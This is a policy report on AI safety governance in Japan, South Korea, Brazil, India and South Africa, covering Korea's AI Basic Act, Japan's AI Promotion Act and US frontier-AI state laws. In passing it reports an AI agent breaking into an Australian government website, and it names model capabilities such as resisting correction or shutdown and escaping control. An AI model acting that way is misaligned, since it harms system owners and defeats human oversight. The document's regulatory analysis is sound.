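# AI safety governance in Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and South Africa, and its influence on global rules

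## Why countries without frontier developers write AI rules

Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and South Africa have all written rules for artificial intelligence, or tried to. None of them hosts a company that trains the most capable AI models. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States and China, but people everywhere use their models or might be harmed by them.

The models at issue are general-purpose AI models, which are trained on broad data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many products by other companies. One model may power a chatbot, a coding tool and a bank's help desk at the same time. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Many general-purpose models are far less capable, so a rule covering all of them applies to far more companies than a rule covering only frontier models.

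These models are awkward to regulate from abroad because training largely fixes what they can do, and a ministry in Brasília or Pretoria usually first encounters a model after its training is finished. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, then tunes it further so that it refuses some requests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, and that nobody can see all of them by looking at one application. They have in mind capabilities such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and resisting correction or shutdown.

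Australia has no frontier developer either. In September 2026, OpenAI notified the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, according to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a report for ZDNet Korea. The government judged the disclosure insufficient, and in November it announced plans for a law that would require frontier companies to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents, with a new regulator to oversee them. The criteria and dates are still to come. Australia had a clear motive for the law, since it had relied on a foreign company to tell it about an intrusion into its own website.

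Countries that depend on foreign models also risk losing access to them. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. Safety rules do not protect a country from losing access in this way. Much national AI policy is therefore about computing power, skills and models that work in local languages, and Schwab and colleagues accept that many governments find these needs more pressing than safety rules.

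International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is, but the term has a narrower meaning in the debate about AI: a country that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, regional rule-maker or participant in international talks. This definition depends little on wealth, so it covers both Japan and South Africa. South Korea is closer to having a frontier developer than the other four countries. Its science ministry counted eight "notable" Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, figures that Brookings repeats. But a model can be notable without being at the frontier, and the Korean models are not yet as good as the best American or Chinese ones.

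A country without frontier developers has no control over the place where models are trained, but it can fine a foreign company that sells to its citizens, and the EU has given itself the power to do so. Schwab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem these countries share when they describe each as having to govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

### Duties on builders and duties on deployers

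Suppose an American company trains an image model, and a firm in Johannesburg builds a photo-editing app on top of it. The model can generate sexual images of children. Who should have prevented that?

A duty on the builder would apply in America before the model's release. The company would have to keep abusive material out of the training data, tune the model to refuse, have testers try to get around the refusals, and withhold the model if they succeeded. If all of that worked, neither the Johannesburg app nor any other app built on the same model could produce the images.

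A duty on the deployer would require the Johannesburg firm to block the requests, scan the model's output, remove anything that got through and report it to the police. South Africa could enforce this fairly easily because the firm is there. But the firm did not choose the training data, and it can do little except filter another company's model. The next firm to use the model would have to build its own filters. If the developer has made the model available for anyone to download, a user can run it at home, and then there is no deployer to regulate.

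In some cases, though, a duty on the deployer works at least as well as one on the developer. A bank in Mumbai knows that it is using a model to turn down loans, and an app maker knows that most of its users are twelve years old, but the model's developer cannot know either. Schwab and colleagues, whose mention of abusive imagery suggested the example above, conclude that duties on developers and duties on deployers cannot straightforwardly replace each other.

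A regulator can also have a capability tested before release, whereas a ban on a use applies only after somebody has misused the model. The same researchers found 127 prohibitions in their twenty jurisdictions, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument the researchers set out, thinks countries without frontier developers should give up trying to constrain those developers and concentrate on how people deploy the models, as most of them already have, judging by these numbers.

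A court or regulator can enforce binding law against those it covers. Soft law, which includes guidelines, codes and strategies, relies on voluntary compliance. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the mapping are in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Each record in the mapping is one section of a document, so the totals reflect the amount of text more than the strength of the obligations. Soft law can still have serious consequences for those who ignore it. For example, AI guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates has no statutory force, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

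Many governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test AI models and develop testing methods. These institutes usually have no enforcement powers, so one may find that a model is dangerous but be unable to make the developer change it.

### The rules developers face in the United States

Frontier developers face binding duties at home, which in America come mainly from three states. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

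*California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, uses a training compute threshold to determine which developers have extra duties. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any the developer later uses to modify the model. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

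Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework, so the law can hold it to its published plan but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be.

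New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, and New York had begun registering them by mid-November 2026. Under the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

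Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. That duty starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the fines match New York's. Lawyers disagree about the three laws' combined effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because, it argues, developers will operate in all three states anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork and note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

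Brazil or India could rely on these laws only up to a point. Anyone can read the published frameworks and transparency reports online, and the definition of catastrophic risk isn't limited to American victims. But the definition is narrow. In California and New York it covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage, and only if the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. It excludes the Johannesburg photo app and a model that discriminates against job applicants in Seoul.

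The incident reports are harder to obtain than the frameworks. California exempts them from its public records law and allows officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments. New York's wording is looser, and its office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Neither state has to warn another country about an incident that affects that country.

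### Where the five countries stand

The table shows the position as of December 2026. The last column uses the member list in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published it after a July meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI.

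| Country | Main instrument | Legal force | AI safety institute | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act (also called the AI Basic Act), in force since January 2026 | Binding, with safety duties for the largest models | Yes | Member |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), plus government guidelines | Statute without fines; the guidelines are soft law | Yes | Member |
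| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, still before Congress | None yet; some binding rules for courts, elections and crimes | None | Not listed |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Soft law; some binding rules for online platforms | Yes | Not listed |
| South Africa | None; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 | General law only | None | Not listed |

Of the five countries, only South Korea has a binding safety duty aimed at developers of very large models, and the reach of that duty is debatable. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty of evaluation on a model developer, but in the body of the paper they count an article of the Korean act as such a duty.

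### Routes to a foreign developer

A government that cannot direct a foreign developer can still try to influence it. Institutes from several countries can test the same models together and agree on methods that developers and independent evaluators can then adopt. A country that sends experts to technical standards committees can shape definitions and tests that companies use around the world. It can also align its law with the EU's AI Act, so that a developer meets similar demands in more than one market. Governments negotiate declarations, codes and treaties at summits and the United Nations. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Governments also set conditions on what they buy and what companies may sell. Supply chains can also give a country influence, since American AI firms need memory chips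 and semiconductor materials from South Korea and Japan.

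## South Korea: a law with safety duties for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to ZDNet Korea. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its Enforcement Decree, which sets thresholds and procedures. Most of the act is industrial policy. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles, and only six of them (Articles 31 to 36) deal mainly with what companies must do. The others cover subjects such as start-ups, training data, data centres and the country's AI Safety Institute.

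The act applies to companies that develop AI or provide products or services built with it. The law firm Cooley explains that it also covers foreign companies if their systems affect users or markets in Korea. AI for defence and national security is exempt. The act has three tracks of duties, and more than one can apply to the same product.

| Track | What triggers it | Who has the duties | Main duties |
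|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (Article 31) | Providing AI that produces text, images, sound or video | The company that provides the service to users | Tell users in advance; label the output |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed area, with a possible serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | The developer and the company using the AI, each for its own stage | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep human oversight and records |
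| The largest models (Article 32) | Training compute, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious harm, all together | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the model | Manage risks throughout the model's life; respond to incidents; report to the science ministry |

### Labels and high-impact uses

Andrew Eichen writes in a guide to the act for the privacy association IAPP that the labelling duty falls entirely on the company that provides the service. A frontier developer that offers its own chatbot in Korea therefore has to comply. If it only sells access to its model and a Korean firm builds the chatbot, the Korean firm has the duty instead. The provider must tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI and mark what the AI produces. An invisible watermark is enough for most output as long as users get one readable notice, but a deepfake video has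 to show a logo throughout.

According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, transparency is likely to be the most immediate compliance issue for American companies. Transparency also accounted for 212 of the 461 questions that the ministry's help desk had received online by late September (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

A label does not stop a model from producing a harmful image. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, gives the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. Under the AI Basic Act, xAI would have had to add a watermark or risk a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Prosecutors would need a separate law on sexual violence to charge whoever made the images.

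The law defines high-impact AI by its use, not by the size of the model. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of pupils. The government can add others by decree.

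Use in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-impact. Suppose a bank in Seoul uses an American model to screen loan applications. Under the ministry's guidelines, as Eichen describes them, the system is generally not high-impact if a loan officer with the authority to decide examines each recommendation. If the officer accepts the recommendations without examining them, the system probably is high-impact. A bank that is unsure may ask the ministry, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

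If the system is high-impact, the bank needs a risk management plan, a way to explain decisions to applicants, protections for users, human supervision, and records kept for five years. The guidelines also treat a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer, so the bank would have both sets of duties. This track therefore affects Korean banks, hospitals and employers much more than the American company whose model they use.

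It is unclear how many systems the law's high-impact category covers. The government said in January that no service in Korea was high-impact yet, because it reserved the category for fully automated systems, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). In *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), however, lawyers at Dentons Lee give credit scoring and loan reviews by commercial banks as their standard example of high-impact AI.

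### The three conditions of Article 32

Article 32 is the part of the act aimed at frontier developers. It applies to an AI system only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The total compute used to train it is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

These safety duties do not appear to be the world's first to be written into law, although Jie reports that Korean officials described them that way. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law, which has the same compute threshold, took effect three weeks before Korea's.

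South Korea's compute figure of 10^26 operations is a total, but Eichen and Lee both give it as a rate, in operations per second. No data centre comes near that speed. One that sustained 10^20 operations per second would reach the Korean total in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute, C, with a standard approximation for language models, C = 6ND. N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). The 6 is roughly how many operations the computer does per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

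If a developer trains a model with 500 billion (5×10^11) parameters on 3×10^13 tokens, the compute is 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25, just below the threshold. With 4×10^13 tokens, it is 1.2×10^26, which is above the threshold. The two versions might be hard to tell apart in use.

The approximation leaves out compute used after the main training run, some of which may count under the Korean rules. The ministry has drafted a binding notice on how to comply with Article 32, which BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, quotes at length in its response. Under the draft, preparing data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) both count towards the total, but a company may leave out compute that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. The smaller version of the model above would cross the threshold if somebody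 trained it on another 3.3 trillion tokens, a ninth of the original amount. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, but a company that adapts a model heavily could use that much.

The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the Korean figure. EU law presumes that any model above it poses systemic risk, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Both versions of the example model would face this presumption. In Korea, the safety duties apply only if a model crosses the threshold and also meets the other two conditions, so the smaller version would be exempt and the larger one might be.

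### Does Article 32 apply to any model yet?

The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the government said no model in the world had reached the 10^26 threshold, but it expected one to soon. When the act took effect in January 2026, the government still believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Jie. The ministry does not appear to have named one since. So the only binding safety duty for developers of very large models in these five countries may not apply to anyone now.

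By December 2026 the January assessment looks doubtful, at least on compute. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and New York is registering developers under a law with the same compute threshold, which suggests that some have crossed it. The government could still maintain that no model meets all three conditions, because "state-of-the-art" and "broad and serious" are open to wide interpretation.

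The ministry also depends on companies to report when a model meets the conditions. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a company's filing deadline starts to run only when someone determines that the conditions hold. The ministry can demand data and inspect companies, but as explained below, it has promised to hold back from investigations for now.

### What a developer would have to do

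A developer covered by Article 32 would have to identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. The details are in the ministry's non-binding guidelines. Eichen's account of them is the fullest in English.

The developer identifies risks from research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and updates the results every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe and likely each risk is. The developer decides which risks to deal with first, gets approval from more senior people for the more serious ones, and repeats the assessment to check whether the fix worked.

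The developer must file its documents within three months of determining that the model meets the criteria, and again within one month if a modification raises the risk or the developer discovers a new risk. These steps do not require it to wait for the ministry's approval or hand over the model for testing. Because of the three-month window, officials may well read the filing when the model is already on sale. This helps explain why Schwab and colleagues could say both that the article makes developers assess their own models and that it does not subject them to anyone else's evaluation.

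Under current guidance, a developer has 24 hours after learning of a safety incident to tell the ministry, seven days to report on its first response, and fifteen days to report on the outcome. The draft notice, which was still open for comment in August 2026, would make these deadlines binding. Korea would then have a shorter general deadline for reporting incidents than New York or California.

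BSA represents the companies, so its request for longer deadlines is unsurprising, but some of its other objections are good. The draft notice defines an incident partly by harm to basic rights, which under the Korean constitution include property, privacy, reputation and the freedom to choose an occupation. Read literally, the notice might require developers to report fairly trivial errors within a day. BSA warns that companies would respond by assessing fewer risks, and that officials would have to find the real emergencies among many minor reports. It proposes limiting incidents to death, serious injury and major property damage. That would solve the problem, but it would also exclude large-scale discrimination and surveillance from the reports.

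Another objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer stops training at 9×10^25 operations and a Korean firm's further training takes the model over the threshold. Under the draft, the Korean firm would have all of the Article 32 duties for the model's entire life, including the original training, about which it knows almost nothing, and the original developer would have none. BSA complains that the draft does not define a substantial modification. The existing guidelines give examples, such as retraining at least a third of the parameters or connecting the model to a high-impact system, but BSA could fairly reply that non-binding examples are a weak basis for a binding duty.

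### Fines, orders and the grace period

A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it had total revenue of at least a trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative submits the company's Article 32 results and deals with the ministry about high-impact AI, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. This gives Korean officials someone they can reach under Korean law even if a developer serves the country entirely from abroad.

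The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to appoint a representative or to notify users that they are dealing with AI. For other breaches, it normally issues a corrective order first and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. Choi and colleagues describe this sequence for the high-impact duties, and Jie's account of the act suggests that Article 32 works the same way.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.003 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in a trillion won. New York's maximum for a first violation is about fifty times as high. Lee contrasts the Korean fine with the EU's €35 million and doubts that it would matter to most medium-sized or large companies. Cooley notes that the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension might hurt a company more than a fine, but the fine for defying one is also capped at 30 million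 won. A frontier developer would therefore obey mainly to keep its Korean customers and its relations with the government.

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fully uses even these powers. Until then, it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, whereas Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. The grace period will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend it.

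### Objections and the government's replies

Business groups mostly object that the act is vague and heavy on paperwork. CCIA (2025), which represents American technology companies, asked the ministry to fix the transparency duties, the process for identifying high-impact AI and the impact assessment requirements before the decree took effect. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. None of those start-ups is likely to train a model with close to 10^26 operations, so the survey is evidence about the rules on labels and high-impact AI, not about Article 32.

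ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the compute threshold as a blunt tool. ITIF, an American think tank, would prefer regulators to judge how AI performs instead of collecting reports on process. The criticism has some merit, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capabilities as training methods improve, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. But a developer can work out compute before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do. Korea softened the threshold by adding two further conditions, so a developer can no longer tell from compute alone whether the law applies.

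Critics in civil society think the act requires too little. Lee reports their complaints that it has few consequences for companies and offers little to people harmed by impersonation or fraud. Lee also reports a warning from Korea's human rights commission that the decree's lack of clarity would create loopholes. AI agents, which take actions on their own, widen the gap in protection for victims. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism from Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee that the act lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an agent causes an accident, or for compensating the victim.

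The government has responded to business concerns with the grace period, the help desk and a promise of minimum regulation. It tells those who want more regulation that the act is a beginning. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters in January. In September, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI down. In a post quoted in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026), Bae argued that a leading country can adjust its speed, but a country still catching up is in a different position. Bae also wanted brakes that work, but it is hard to see how the act provides them when its fines are small and its inspection regime is suspended.

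### Amendments

The Assembly has already amended the act once, mainly to promote the industry. The changes, the last of which took effect on 21 July 2026, encourage public bodies to buy AI products and support people who have difficulty using AI. The government's draft decree extended this group to job seekers and farmers (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026).

Members of the Assembly then proposed more far-reaching changes. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), and all nine were still pending in early August. The most important bill for frontier developers, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Officials could then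 act on a model based on its capabilities, without waiting for its developer to decide that it met the conditions of Article 32.

A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would split the labelling duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add visible ones. Foreign developers would then have a labelling duty even when they only supply the model. Other bills would exempt simple photo editing from labelling, or extend the high-impact AI category to systems that assign work to employees.

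The ministry is working on its own revision. In March it set up a study group of about 50 people from academia, industry and civil society, and in September a smaller group began drafting articles from their discussions. Amendments are planned for the last quarter of the year. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them. ZDNet Korea reports that the drafters may write two versions of an article where members disagree sharply.

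On 6 November the National AI Strategy Council, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, adopted a framework for AI legislation. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The council wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. The main exception is defence and national security, which the act does not cover.

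For companies, the council prefers clarifying existing rules to adding new duties. It would support quick legislation if the misuse of AI became a real danger to life, safety or basic rights and existing law could not deal with it. Kim Sung-won's bill has the right form, since it amends the Basic Act, but it would add the sort of burden the council hopes to avoid. The bill's supporters would have to show that the danger is already real, but the government's last public position was that no model in the world was dangerous and advanced enough to come under Article 32.

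## Japan: a law without fines and a voluntary code for the G7

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no fines, risk categories or training compute threshold. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, almost five months before South Korea's act. The government is now preparing a bill that would add safety duties and penalties, because officials found that some companies did not cooperate with inquiries under the present law.

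The AI Promotion Act, which Japanese Law Translation (2025) publishes in English, has 28 articles. Most give tasks to the government, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and data sets, and training people. Japan's Cabinet Office says on its page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* that Japan lags in developing and using AI while many of its people worry about the risks. The act is meant to deal with both problems, but it does much more to promote AI than to address those worries.

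The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Headquarters drafts a Basic Plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts. The Headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments. It can also ask anyone else, including companies, to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary".

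Article 7 contains the only real duty on companies. Anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business, must cooperate with the government's measures. The same duty applies to a frontier developer and a hotel that uses a chatbot. The article doesn't require developers to test models, write safety plans or report accidents. It also urges companies to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries.

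### When a foreign developer ignores the government

The government's main power over companies is in Article 16, under which the government is to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and then give guidance and advice, provide information or "take other necessary measures". The act doesn't mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyer's guide, reports that Diet discussions made clear that it should apply to them too.

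Suppose criminals use an American company's AI agent to find flaws in a Japanese hospital's network and lock its patient records. The government wants to know whether the developer tested the agent for this, and it wants the developer to tighten the safeguards. It could take the following steps:

1. **Ask for information.** Officials can request the developer's test results and its records of the attack. Article 7 obliges the developer to cooperate, but the act provides no penalty if it refuses, and no power to search its offices.
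2. **Investigate without the developer.** Officials can gather evidence from the hospital, the police and outside researchers. Japan's AI Safety Institute can test the version of the model that the public uses. None of them can see what the developer knew before release.
3. **Give guidance.** The government can advise the developer to block certain requests or watch for similar attacks. The developer may decline.
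4. **Go public.** According to Chambers, the government can disclose information about the case and name the company if it thinks this necessary. The act has no article expressly about naming companies, so officials would have to rely on the general wording of Article 16.
5. **Use other laws.** Prosecutors can charge the criminals, and regulators can check whether the hospital protected its records properly. These laws mostly concern people who use AI or hold data, so they may do little about the way the developer built and tested its model.

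After that, the government would have to ask the Diet for stronger powers. Publicity might still work on a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, since those customers care about their suppliers' reputations. It would work less well on a developer with few Japanese customers, or one whose model people can download and run themselves.

Article 16 is also hard to apply to near misses. If the hospital had stopped the attack in time, officials might struggle to identify a case in which somebody's rights had been infringed. Experts advising the government discussed this problem in October 2026, including whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only possible. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) describes the meeting. The minutes, which don't name the speakers, also record an opinion that voluntary information-gathering works in some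 areas and not in others.

The first of the five steps has already failed. The same group recorded in its 18 November outline of conclusions that the government had conducted inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) points out that the group didn't name the businesses or describe the inquiries. The businesses may not have been frontier developers. But they evidently felt free to ignore the act's only real obligation on companies, the duty to cooperate.

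### Two sets of guidelines

Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. They are soft law, intended for everyone who develops or uses AI, and Chambers lists five principles for businesses:

- govern AI across the whole organisation
- be transparent enough for people affected by the AI to trust it
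- make it adequately safe
- keep the business running securely
- take account of everyone with an interest in the data that AI depends on

None of the five specifies how much testing is enough. The *AI Guidelines for Business* are more practical. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the communications and economy ministries issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, with separate advice for developers, companies that provide AI services and businesses that use them. The guidelines cover safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and include tools for managing risk.

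The business guidelines are useful to a Japanese manufacturer that wants to know what a careful company does, and a customer can make parts of them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. A frontier developer probably learns little from them, since it employs its own safety researchers. The guidelines could affect its behaviour only if officials or customers insisted on them.

### The Basic Plans of 2025 and 2026

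The cabinet adopted Japan's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025. It aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government intended to revise the plan about once a year, but *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is dated 14 July, less than seven months after the first. Officials had Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models in mind when they drafted the second plan, according to a Jiji Press report carried in Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

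| Subject | First plan, 23 December 2025 | Second plan, 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | One new technology among several | The main subject; rules for ministries that use agents, and a review of who is responsible when agents cause harm |
| Cyber risk | One item in a list of risks; better policing of AI-enabled crime | Agents that find and exploit flaws on their own; frontier models to check the government's critical systems |
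| Sovereignty | More development at home | "AI Sovereignty": no excessive dependence on any one country or company |
| International governance | Promote the Hiroshima Process | Expand the Hiroshima Process, lead talks on frontier AI and hold an AI summit in Japan |

The first plan treated AI agents mainly as an opportunity. In the second, the government worries that one agent's malfunction could spread to others and cause a large-scale failure, and that nobody will know who is responsible for what an agent did. It still wants agents throughout Japanese industry and government, largely because the country is short of workers. About 180,000 government employees already have access to GENAI, the state's generative AI service, and the second plan would add agents to it.

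The change on cyber risk was larger. In December the government had promised "appropriate measures" against AI-enabled attacks but gave little detail. In July it set out Project YATA-Shield, under which officials warn operators of critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance. The government also plans to use frontier models to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do, and to have the AI Safety Institute study how good new models are at hacking. To do this, Japan would need early access to the foreign models it considers a threat.

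That dependence helps to explain the new language about sovereignty. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May, already had a section headed "From 'Sovereign AI' to 'AI Sovereignty'". In the second plan, AI sovereignty means having a choice of suppliers more than making everything at home. GENAI, for example, is supposed to let ministries switch between models from different companies. The plan also aims to make Japan's chips, equipment and materials harder for others to do without.

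In the June draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government wanted more autonomy in computing power, data platforms and applications for areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. The cabinet's final text in July added models to that list. The plan doesn't explain why, but Japanese users had lost access to two Anthropic models in June because of the American export-control directive. Being able to switch suppliers would help if one company withdrew its models, but not if Washington restricted all American models at once.

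On international governance, both plans rely on the Hiroshima Process, technical standards and the network of AI safety institutes. In the second, the government adds work through the United Nations and promises an AI summit in Japan "at an early date". The second plan also gives more attention to frontier models, and in it the government promises for the first time to keep the AI Promotion Act itself under review. In the first plan, it promised only to use the existing Article 16.

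### A bill with penalties

A working group of seven, including law professors, lawyers and business people, met for the review on 28 October 2026 and had a first draft two weeks later. The Cabinet Office's staff separated models above a certain level of capability from all other AI, and a few specific risks from the rest. They thought only highly capable models with those specific risks needed binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with everything else, including ordinary discrimination or copyright disputes.

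The outline of 18 November narrowed the specific risks to severe disruption from AI that behaves unexpectedly or that people misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Providers of highly capable models would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders.

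The penalties would apply to companies that refused to report or disobeyed the government, but not to companies that merely had poor safeguards. The working group rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI because it wanted to keep Japan's policy of promoting the technology. In the hospital example, the developer would have to report the attack, and officials could order it to fix the safeguards. They could punish it for disobeying them, but not for releasing an unsafe agent.

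Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. The working group thought the provider of the underlying model should carry the main safety duty, and it was wary of giving the same duty to every company that builds the model into a product. South Korea's draft notice could do the opposite and pass all the duties to a local firm whose further training takes a model over the threshold. The Japanese approach is fairer to that firm if officials can make the foreign company comply. Some of the experts warned that the law would burden mostly Japanese companies if officials could not make foreign ones comply.

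Japan hasn't decided how to define a highly capable model. The staff gave the experts the European figure of 10^25 operations and the Californian figure of 10^26 for comparison. At the first meeting, someone objected to compute thresholds for the same reason as critics in South Korea, and suggested that the law should also use a measure of capabilities.

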